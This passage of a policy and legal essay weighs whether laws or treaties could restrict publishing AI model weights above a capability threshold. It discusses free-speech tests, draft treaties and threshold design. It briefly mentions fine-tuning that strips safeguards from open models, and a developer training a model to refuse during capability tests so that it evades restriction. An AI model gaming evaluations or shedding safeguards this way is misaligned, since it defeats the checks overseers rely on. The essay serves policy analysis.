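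They add that a safety standard would not be unconstitutional merely because no developer could yet meet it. They compare it to a ban on outdoor fires in a dry year, which also stops protesters from burning effigies. But a fire ban ends when it rains, while a ban on releasing weights might last until someone invents safeguards that users cannot remove, which may never happen.

Courts also consider what other ways a speaker has to communicate. A developer who was refused a licence could still publish a paper and offer hosted access, but researchers who need the weights could not do their work. The law would be easier to defend if it let those researchers obtain the weights privately. The Harvard Law Review describes the EAR's exemption for published information as a way of writing First Amendment values into the rules. Requiring a licence to publish weights would remove that exemption for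 the models covered, and the government could no longer argue that its controls spare published information, an argument that has helped it in court before.

### When the danger is in the answers

The narrow law targets a model that can attack computers. If Congress instead targeted models that can explain how to make a biological weapon, the harm would come from what a person learns by reading the model's answers. A court might then decide that the law targeted content and apply strict scrutiny.

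Mark and Scher think the government could still win. They cite *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), in which the Supreme Court let the government forbid Americans to train designated terrorist groups to resolve disputes peacefully. The government did not have to prove that an attack was imminent. But the law in *Holder* covered help given directly to those groups or in coordination with them, and left people free to speak independently. A developer who posts weights for everyone is not working with a terrorist group, even if such a group downloads them. The precedent shows that courts defer to the government on national security, but it doesn't directly support a ban on publication.

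### The tests in human rights treaties

Most countries have also accepted a human rights test for restrictions on publication. Article 19 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights protects the freedom to share information and ideas through any medium and across borders. Article 10 of the European Convention on Human Rights is similar. Under both, a restriction must have a basis in law and be necessary for, and proportionate to, a legitimate aim.

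Whether weights are speech would matter less in Europe than in the United States. The European Court of Human Rights applies Article 10 to the means of communication as well as the message. In 2013 it accepted that the founders of The Pirate Bay, a file-sharing site, had exercised freedom of expression by giving others a way to share files, though it found their convictions justified. Open Future's *Code is speech, and speech is free* (2023) argues that AI models communicate ideas because they encode knowledge from their training data. A European court would probably accept one of these arguments and then consider the reasons for the restriction.

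Legality requires that people can find a rule and foresee how officials will apply it, and that the rule limits officials' discretion. The broad law and a private letter to one company would both have difficulty meeting this test. A threshold based on a model's world ranking would also be doubtful unless the law specified which ranking to use. The Dutch licence requirement for Fouchier's flu paper raised a similar problem, because officials had never before applied the regulation to a life-science manuscript.

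A restriction on speech must serve a legitimate aim. Article 19(3) of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights allows restrictions to protect national security, public order, public health or morals, and the rights or reputations of others. Article 10 of the European Convention on Human Rights has a longer list that includes preventing crime. Neither mentions a country's technological lead or its companies' profits, so a government that restricted weights mainly to keep valuable technology at home would need another justification. Preventing cyberattacks clearly qualifies as a legitimate aim.

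The UN Human Rights Committee, which monitors the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, says a restriction on expression is necessary only if the government shows a direct and immediate connection between the expression and the threat, and uses the least intrusive means that would work. The least intrusive means requirement is stricter than American intermediate scrutiny. A government would have to explain why, instead of blocking publication of the weights, it could not require safety tests or delay the release for a few weeks while companies fixed their software.

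The European Court of Human Rights can allow prior restraints, but it examines them with great care. In 1991 it considered British orders that stopped newspapers from reporting the contents of *Spycatcher*, a former intelligence officer's memoir. The court accepted the orders before the book came out in the United States, but not afterwards, because the information was no longer secret. By the same reasoning, a government could more easily justify stopping the first publication of a model's weights than stopping people from sharing copies afterwards.

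**Proportionality.** Open Future accepts that governments may sometimes limit expression, but says a precautionary ban on sharing open models would be disproportionate. It compares releasing a model to publishing a book on how to set up a biology laboratory, which a few readers might misuse. It also objects that fears of catastrophe were largely speculation. This objection is weaker now than it was in 2023, because researchers have since measured what models can do in cyberattacks. The comparison with a book also understates the danger of a model that can do much of the work itself. The narrow law would have a reasonable chance of passing the proportionality test if the government had evidence about the particular model and lifted the restriction once an equally capable model was public.

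The right to free expression is much easier to enforce in some countries than in others. A European company that is refused an export license can challenge the refusal in its national courts and eventually at the European Court of Human Rights. The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights protects individuals, not companies, so a researcher would have to bring any complaint under it. The United States ratified the covenant on the understanding that people could not rely on it directly in American courts, and China has signed but not ratified it.

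## Whether an international agreement could restrict publishing weights above a capability level

Governments could agree to restrict the publication of the most capable models, and they already have treaties on tools for breaking digital locks and for hacking. The First Amendment would still apply to any restrictions the United States adopted under such an agreement. But an agreement could answer the common objection to national controls that foreign developers will publish similar models anyway. Its effect would depend mostly on whether China joined and how members responded when someone outside the agreement published a model above the capability limit.

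### What a treaty can authorise

In *Reid v. Covert* (1957), Justice Hugo Black wrote that no agreement with a foreign country can give Congress or the president a power "free from the restraints of the Constitution". The case concerned Clarice Covert, who killed her husband, an American air force sergeant, at an airbase in England in 1953. An agreement with Britain let American military courts try servicemen's relatives there, and a court-martial convicted her without a jury. The Supreme Court held that the military had no power to try her.

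Black wrote for only four justices, but a majority later applied the same principle to speech. In *Boos v. Barry* (1988), the Court struck down a Washington, D.C., law that banned signs near an embassy if they would bring the embassy's government into disrepute. The law's defenders argued that it carried out America's treaty duty to protect the dignity of foreign missions, but the Court held that an interest does not become compelling merely because international law recognises it. So if a licence requirement for weights would be unconstitutional in an ordinary statute, it would also be unconstitutional in a law that carried out a treaty.

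The United States has sometimes handled such conflicts by refusing part of a treaty. When it ratified the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights in 1992, it rejected any duty to restrict free speech under Article 20, which requires countries to ban war propaganda and incitement to hatred. A similar reservation to a treaty on weights could leave other countries bound by a rule that many of the leading laboratories did not have to follow. A narrower solution is to limit the duty in the treaty's text. The 1988 United Nations convention on drug trafficking requires its members to criminalise public incitement to drug offences only as far as their constitutional principles allow.

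A treaty could still help the American government in court by changing the facts. A rule that bound only Americans would be hard to defend under *Junger* while Chinese developers published models of similar ability. If every country able to train such models had accepted the same limit, the government could argue much more convincingly that refusing a licence would prevent the capability from becoming publicly available.

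Each country would also have to change its own law. A treaty needs the consent of two-thirds of the US Senate, and in *Medellín v. Texas* (2008) the Supreme Court confirmed that many treaties have no force in American courts until Congress passes a law to carry them out. Congress passed such a law in 1998 to apply the Chemical Weapons Convention to private companies, and it amended the Clean Air Act to carry out the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025), a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), mentions both laws. An informal agreement on control lists would be quicker, because BIS could adopt it by amending its regulations.

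### Three ways to write the obligation

Governments could agree to adopt a shared control list, to require a license for publishing weights, or to punish publication, and each would affect developers differently.

| | Shared control list, with the public-domain exemption switched off | Duty to license first publication | Duty to criminalise release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binding in international law | No, if it follows the Wassenaar model | Yes | Yes |
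| Permission needed before the upload | Yes, where national law treats the upload as an export | Yes | No |
| Sharing copies of a published file | Needs a licence too | Free | Depends on how the treaty defines release |

Members of the Wassenaar Arrangement could add weights above a set capability level to their shared control list and state that the public-domain exemption does not cover them. The list's retail exemption similarly excludes encryption products. In American law, BIS has excluded files for making guns from the exemption for published information.

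Removing the exemption entirely for listed weights would restrict more than necessary. If a Chinese company published a listed model, a student in Utrecht would need an export licence to send the file to a friend in Brazil, even though the friend could download it anyway. Members could avoid this by stating only that the exemption does not cover the first publication of listed weights. That would settle the ambiguity in favour of the narrow reading for listed models only.

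Membership is a more serious difficulty. Wassenaar works by consensus, so Russia can veto additions to the control list. China is not a member. Each member also decides how to apply the list, so one could declare that posting a file on a website is not an export.

A binding treaty could require each government to review weights above the capability level and decide whether to license them before anyone publishes them. It would have to state when a government must refuse a licence. China's draft controls already require a licence for first publication, but the ministry promises to grant it automatically, so China could comply with a treaty that required only licensing without stopping any release. The treaty would also need a rule on jurisdiction, because otherwise a company could train a model in a strict country and publish it through a subsidiary in a lenient one.

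American law would limit who could decide whether weights may be published. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, medium-sized training runs need written approval from both American and Chinese inspectors, and either may withhold it. If a treaty applied the same procedure to publication, a Chinese official could stop an American from publishing, and no American judge could make that official justify the decision. This would almost certainly fail the *Freedman* test if weights are speech. Each country's own officials would therefore have to decide, by a short deadline and subject to review by that country's courts. The treaty would also have to provide that a country does not break it by obeying a court that overturns a refusal. The protections Vagle recommends for domestic licensing would be just as important under a treaty.

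An international agreement could commit governments to punishing anyone who knowingly publishes weights above a set capability level, instead of requiring permission before publication. This would avoid the procedural objections to prior restraint, though a court could still find that the punishment burdens speech too heavily. But punishment comes after the weights have spread. The threat of it would deter a large company with executives and assets in the country, and do little against an anonymous uploader.

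A knowledge requirement would also give developers a reason not to test their models, since a company that never measured a model's hacking skills could say it did not know the model exceeded the capability limit. The treaty would therefore need to require testing too. If developers already had to test, requiring a licence to publish would add little work for them and would give officials a chance to act before the weights were released.

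Requiring a license to publish weights, with criminal penalties for publishing without one, is probably the strongest of these designs. It applies at first publication, the only point at which a control can work, and leaves people free to share what is already public.

### What existing proposals say about releasing weights

The best-known draft treaties are mainly about training. An early example, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), proposed a worldwide moratorium on dangerous AI development, drawing on the nuclear and chemical weapons treaties. In *A Narrow Path* (2024), the campaign group ControlAI proposed a twenty-year halt to the development of superintelligence, supported by licensing and international institutions. The plan's main controls also apply to development, the stage before publication.

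MIRI's 2025 draft agreement is the most detailed. It would ban training runs above 10<sup>24</sup> operations, slightly less than DeepSeek-R1 used, and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup>. It would also ban adding more than 10<sup>23</sup> operations of training to an existing model. An executive council, initially made up of the United States and China, would supervise a technical body that enforced these limits.

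None of the draft's fifteen articles deals with releasing weights. Article VIII forbids people to publish or teach prohibited research, such as new methods that would greatly reduce the computation needed to train a powerful general model, but a company could still publish weights that it had trained lawfully. The omission makes sense if the treaty works, because nobody would have trained a dangerous model to release.

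The treaty may not cover the release of models that already exist. A laboratory that had trained a closed model with 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations before the treaty took effect could arguably still publish its weights afterwards. Other members might object that the release broke the general duty in Article I not to permit activities that materially advance towards superintelligence, but no article explicitly prohibits it. Scher and colleagues accept that governments cannot stop people from using models whose weights are already public, and would instead try to stop large modifications to them. They counted between 50 and 100 models trained above 10<sup>24</sup> operations by the middle of 2025, many of them open.

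A limit on training computation would not protect a model's safeguards, because compromising them can take far too little computation to fall under any such limit. *The Open-Weight Paradox* reports that researchers compromised one model's safety training with only ten examples, for less than $0.20.

The draft's hardware rules would help more. They would require anyone with more computing power or memory than 16 Nvidia H100 chips provide to keep their chips in a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s have 1,280 gigabytes of memory. Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion weights would take up 1,400 gigabytes even at half a byte each, so the whole model would not quite fit on the largest unmonitored cluster, though many smaller models would fit easily.

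MIRI's shorter-term suggestions come closer to a rule on publication. They include working with China on standards for open weights and for tests of whether models help people make biological weapons or other weapons of mass destruction. In a possible early stage of cooperation, the two governments would notify each other before major training runs and deployments above agreed thresholds. If an open release counted as a deployment, the United States would notify China before an American release, but China could not stop it.

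*A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) proposes dividing models into tiers and barring open release only for the most capable tier, so that people could keep downloading and adapting the rest. Özcan and colleagues propose making openness depend on evidence of safety, and they noted in July 2025 that countries had no consensus on open weights. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) points out that government bodies in Britain and the United States have acknowledged that restricting open releases of frontier models is one of the strongest available safeguards. It adds that no clear procedure exists for doing so.

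### The meetings of 2026

Diplomats discussed AI often in 2026, but they do not appear to have agreed to anything that would limit the publication of weights. Twenty-one Asia-Pacific economies, including the United States and China, endorsed open-source AI with "strong security assurance" in Chengdu on 23 July, according to The News International's *US, China agree on open-source AI security at APEC* (2026). That phrase could support safety tests before release, but it includes no rule for models that fail them.

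Presidents Trump and Xi met in Washington in late September and agreed to set up a channel for handling incidents involving AI, as ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) and CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported. Either government could use the channel to warn the other that somebody had published a dangerous model, but neither could withdraw the model by then. The two presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November and agreed to establish "minimum guardrails" for AI, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). They discussed superintelligence but did not settle on a definition. The guardrails could eventually include a rule on weights, though nothing reported from Shenzhen suggests that they already do.

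The World AI Cooperation Organization, which China launched in Shanghai in July, leans towards open models. Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) reports that 29 countries signed its founding agreement, including Russia, Indonesia and Pakistan. The United States did not sign. According to CCTV News, the organization will encourage its members to build an open-source ecosystem together, and membership will not unnecessarily constrain a country's AI development. Caixin's *World AI Cooperation Organization Established in Shanghai* (2026) reports that UN Secretary-General António Guterres also praised open source at the launch as an important way to share AI's abilities widely.

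Webster (2026) concludes in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that the Chinese government has not yet decided how to balance open source with "security and controllability", both of which Xi called for in his speech at the launch. With its October draft in force, China could join a licensing treaty simply by starting to refuse some applications.

### Setting the line by training compute

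Negotiators would have to choose a measure that rivals could check and that developers could not easily avoid. Training compute is the usual candidate, and inspectors can check the amount a developer reports against records of chip use. Scher and colleagues say they would have preferred to limit training by what a model can do, but nobody can confidently predict a model's abilities before training it.

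That reason is much weaker for a rule on publication, because by then the model exists and people can test it. Compute would still be useful, since a government could require tests for every model trained with more than a certain amount of it, without assuming that all of them were dangerous.

A fixed compute threshold also becomes outdated quickly. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls by two-thirds each year. If a model needs 10<sup>26</sup> operations to reach a dangerous level today, an equally able model would need about 3.3 × 10<sup>25</sup> next year and 1.1 × 10<sup>25</sup> the year after, so a threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> would cover neither. A sudden advance could make the threshold outdated at once. By one estimate, the transformer, the architecture behind most modern language models, cut the computation required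 by a factor of about seven.

To help keep its thresholds current, the MIRI draft lets the head of its technical body change them immediately in an emergency. The change expires after thirty days unless the executive council approves it, and either the United States or China could block that approval. This is much faster than amending a treaty, but either country would have a strong reason to block approval if its own companies were about to publish weights.

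Developers could also manipulate the count. They might train a small model on a large model's answers, or split one training run into several that looked separate. They could also use less precise numbers and claim that each operation should count for less. The MIRI draft addresses this last method by using the higher of the raw total and its equivalent at a standard precision.

### Setting the line by tests or rankings

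Tests measure the danger more directly. A treaty could, for example, restrict any model that completed a given share of realistic cyberattacks, regardless of its size. But a developer could train the model to refuse during the test, knowing that users would remove the refusals after downloading it. Testers would therefore need a version without safeguards, and would have to make a serious effort to draw out its abilities, as a skilled attacker would.

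A model's test result can also go out of date even if the model doesn't change. Scher and colleagues warn that someone may discover a new prompting method that makes an old model perform much better. Giving the model better tools could have a similar effect. Officials can retest a closed model, but retesting an open one would only show capabilities they had already allowed to be released.

Tests sometimes separate models poorly. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* reports that OpenAI tested its open model gpt-oss-120b in August 2025 on practical knowledge useful for making biological weapons. The model scored only 1.2 percentage points below the company's best closed model, and the top models were within five points of a human expert's estimated score. A threshold in that range would allow one model and forbid another with nearly the same score. The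 parties would also have to share tests about dangerous subjects with their rivals, who might use the questions to prepare their own models.

Ranking models avoids some of this because it needs no agreement on an absolute level of danger. China's draft restricts models that rank among the world's top ten. A ranking rule delays publication for an unknown time, since a developer can publish freely once ten better models exist. The delay might help defenders, who would have had time to use stronger models to repair their software. But a model can still be dangerous after others overtake it, and if progress stopped, the top ten would stay restricted however safe they were. Companies could also fill several places on the list with versions of one model.

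The most workable rule would use a low compute threshold to decide which developers must submit a model for testing, and a test of specific abilities to decide whether they may publish its weights. Rankings are too easy to manipulate, and they measure a model's relative performance better than its danger.

### When a country outside the agreement publishes

Suppose the United States, the European Union's member states, Japan and several other countries agree to stop anyone from publishing a model that scores above 60 on a shared test of hacking ability. China doesn't join, and a Chinese company then publishes a model that scores 65. One American laboratory wants to publish a model that scores 62, and another has a model that scores 70.

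| Model | If the line stays at 60 | If the line rises to match the best open model |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese open model, score 65 | Anyone can download it | Anyone can download it |
| American model, score 62 | Restricted | Free to publish |
| American model, score 70 | Restricted | Restricted |

If the line stays at 60, people in member countries can still download the Chinese model, so restricting the model that scores 62 no longer keeps any hacking ability from anyone. It only leads users who want a strong open model to choose the Chinese one. The laboratory could also argue in an American court that the rule burdens its speech for no benefit. Restricting the model that scores 70 still has a purpose, because that model is more dangerous than anything people can download.

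If the threshold rises to 65, the parties give up only the part of the control that has stopped working. BIS's 2025 rule also used a moving threshold, but it compared models by the number of operations used to train them. A treaty should instead compare test results for each dangerous ability separately. A Chinese model that was excellent at hacking but poor at biology would then justify publishing models with similar hacking ability, but not models that could help someone make a pathogen.

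If the capability limit rises whenever a developer outside the agreement releases a stronger model, the most permissive capable developer in the world sets the limit for everyone. This could also tempt companies to cheat. A laboratory that wanted to publish a restricted model might secretly pass it to a partner outside the agreement, wait for the partner to release it, and then claim that the limit had risen. The parties could discourage this by refusing to lift the restriction for any developer that had helped with the release, but the leaked model would still be public.

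The example is close to the present situation. If an American laboratory reached a new level of hacking skill in January, a Chinese company would probably publish the weights of an equivalent model between May and August, given the lag of four to seven months that Hedlin cites. An agreement without China could therefore delay publication by at most those few months. It would cause that delay only if a laboratory in a member country would otherwise have published in January, and the companies with the strongest models mostly keep their weights private.

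If China joined, the delay could be much longer. Scher and colleagues estimate that if both countries stopped advancing, the next closest developer would catch up in perhaps a couple of years. That estimate is for building a comparable model, which the developer might choose not to publish.

The parties would have few good ways to respond to a release from a country outside the agreement. The MIRI draft would deny AI chips to countries that stayed out and, as a last resort, would permit sabotage or military strikes to prevent superintelligence. Withholding chips would follow Khawam's advice to apply export controls at chokepoints, and might slow development of the country's next model. Attacking a data centre after the weights were public would not affect the copies. A public release is easy to detect, unlike secret training, so a treaty on publication would need far fewer inspectors than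 one on training.

### The case for a limit

Supporters of a restriction mainly argue that nobody can undo a release if the model proves dangerous, whereas a developer who waits can still publish if it proves safe. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) reports that people have already fine-tuned thousands of open text models specifically to disable their safeguards.

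This is a strong argument for a delay, but it does not show how long the delay should last. It also leaves out how likely the harm is, as Judge Warren's reasoning about the hydrogen bomb article did. A treaty would meet much of this objection if it required evidence about a particular ability and made each refusal expire unless officials renewed it with new evidence.

Opponents also reply that closed models are not safe either. *The Open-Weight Paradox* cites an experiment in which researchers removed the safeguards of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo through the company's own fine-tuning service, without having the weights. The experiment shows that companies should be careful about offering fine-tuning, but the two situations still differ because OpenAI could close the account or withdraw the service.

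A limit also looks practical because few organisations can train the most capable models. The United States has about three-quarters of the world's AI supercomputer performance and China about 15%, according to Epoch AI figures reproduced in *The Open-Weight Paradox*. An agreement between these two governments could therefore cover most of the laboratories able to train such models. Nuclear treaties have had to cover many more countries that could plausibly build a bomb.

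The counterargument is that this advantage fades for any given capability level as training methods improve and older chips spread. DeepSeek produced a model close to the frontier in January 2025 despite American chip controls. A treaty could restrict publishing the weights of the newest models while they remained expensive to produce, but it would have to lift the restriction on each capability level once many developers could reproduce it. A threshold that rose over time would do this automatically.

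### Sovereignty and research

For much of the world, open weights are the only way to have an advanced model that no foreign company can switch off. *The Open-Weight Paradox* cites a survey that found public cloud data centres in only 39 countries, 30 of which offered the chips AI needs. Countries without that hardware cannot train a large model, but they can download a finished one and adapt a small version to run on ordinary servers. A treaty written by the United States and China would decide whether these countries could keep doing so, without giving them a say.

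The restriction would be less severe if it covered only the most capable models, because people could still download the rest. A government that wants a model to answer questions about farming in a local language probably does not need one with the most advanced hacking abilities. Countries that did need the strongest models would have to rely on hosted access, which the American government cut off for all foreigners in June 2026. The treaty could promise members continued access, much as the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty promises help with civilian nuclear power. Countries outside the leading group would have good reason to demand that promise before signing.

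Restricting weights could also hinder security research. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) points out that defenders can inspect open models and run them on their own machines to find vulnerabilities, which makes defenders faster and less dependent on a few suppliers. A treaty could preserve much of this benefit by allowing developers to share restricted weights privately with vetted researchers and security teams. Officials would then have to choose who qualified, and large institutions with lawyers and secure buildings would qualify much more easily than a small university or an independent expert.

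### Concentration of power

A ban on publication would protect hosted models from free competitors in an already concentrated market. Three providers account for roughly 88% of American businesses' use of AI models through APIs, according to the World Economic Forum's *Open-weight AI turns rented access into owned infrastructure* (2026), whose author works for Reflection, an AI company with an interest in the subject. Whatever the exact figure, if only a few companies and governments could hold the strongest models, they would gain economic and political power over everyone else.

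Supporters of a limit can answer that publishing weights spreads this power less than it seems to. The largest models need expensive hardware, so the companies that own data centres keep much of their advantage. Even so, a limit that lasted for years would probably strengthen the leading laboratories, which is another reason to let it lapse once similar models are public.

The companies that opposed a ban in July 2026 objected to "premature" restrictions, according to EconoTimes' *Technology Coalition Urges U.S. to Avoid Premature Open-Weight AI Limits* (2026). Governments could meet that objection by agreeing in advance on the test results that would trigger a restriction and leaving publication unrestricted until a model reached them.

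### Displacement to unsupervised channels

*The Open-Weight Paradox* makes a different objection, that restrictions may reduce what governments can see without reducing the danger much. If people cannot get a model through normal channels, they may use smuggled chips, foreign providers or unofficial copies. The paper cites an American prosecution of a network that smuggled at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips, and a 2025 survey of 302 security executives in which 69% of organisations suspected or had evidence that employees were using forbidden AI tools.

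These examples show that people evade rules when they badly want something that already exists, as when an office worker secretly uses a public chatbot. They are weaker evidence about a rule on first publication, because nobody can secretly download weights that have never left a laboratory unless someone steals them. The displacement argument is strongest when a foreign model of similar ability is already available, and a capability threshold that rose with the best open model would lift the restriction in that case.

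The paper accepts that more activity would stay visible to auditors if governments provided an alternative, such as subsidised access to monitored cloud services. It prefers to leave weights open and put the controls in the hardware, using chips that can prove what they are running and an international body, somewhat like the International Atomic Energy Agency, to check them. This would preserve the freedom to publish, but it depends on equipment that governments do not yet have. Scher and colleagues think that reliable controls of this kind are two to five years away, and chips without them would remain in use after that. This approach would also require governments to supervise what people run on their computers, which could intrude on ordinary users far more than licensing a handful of laboratories would.
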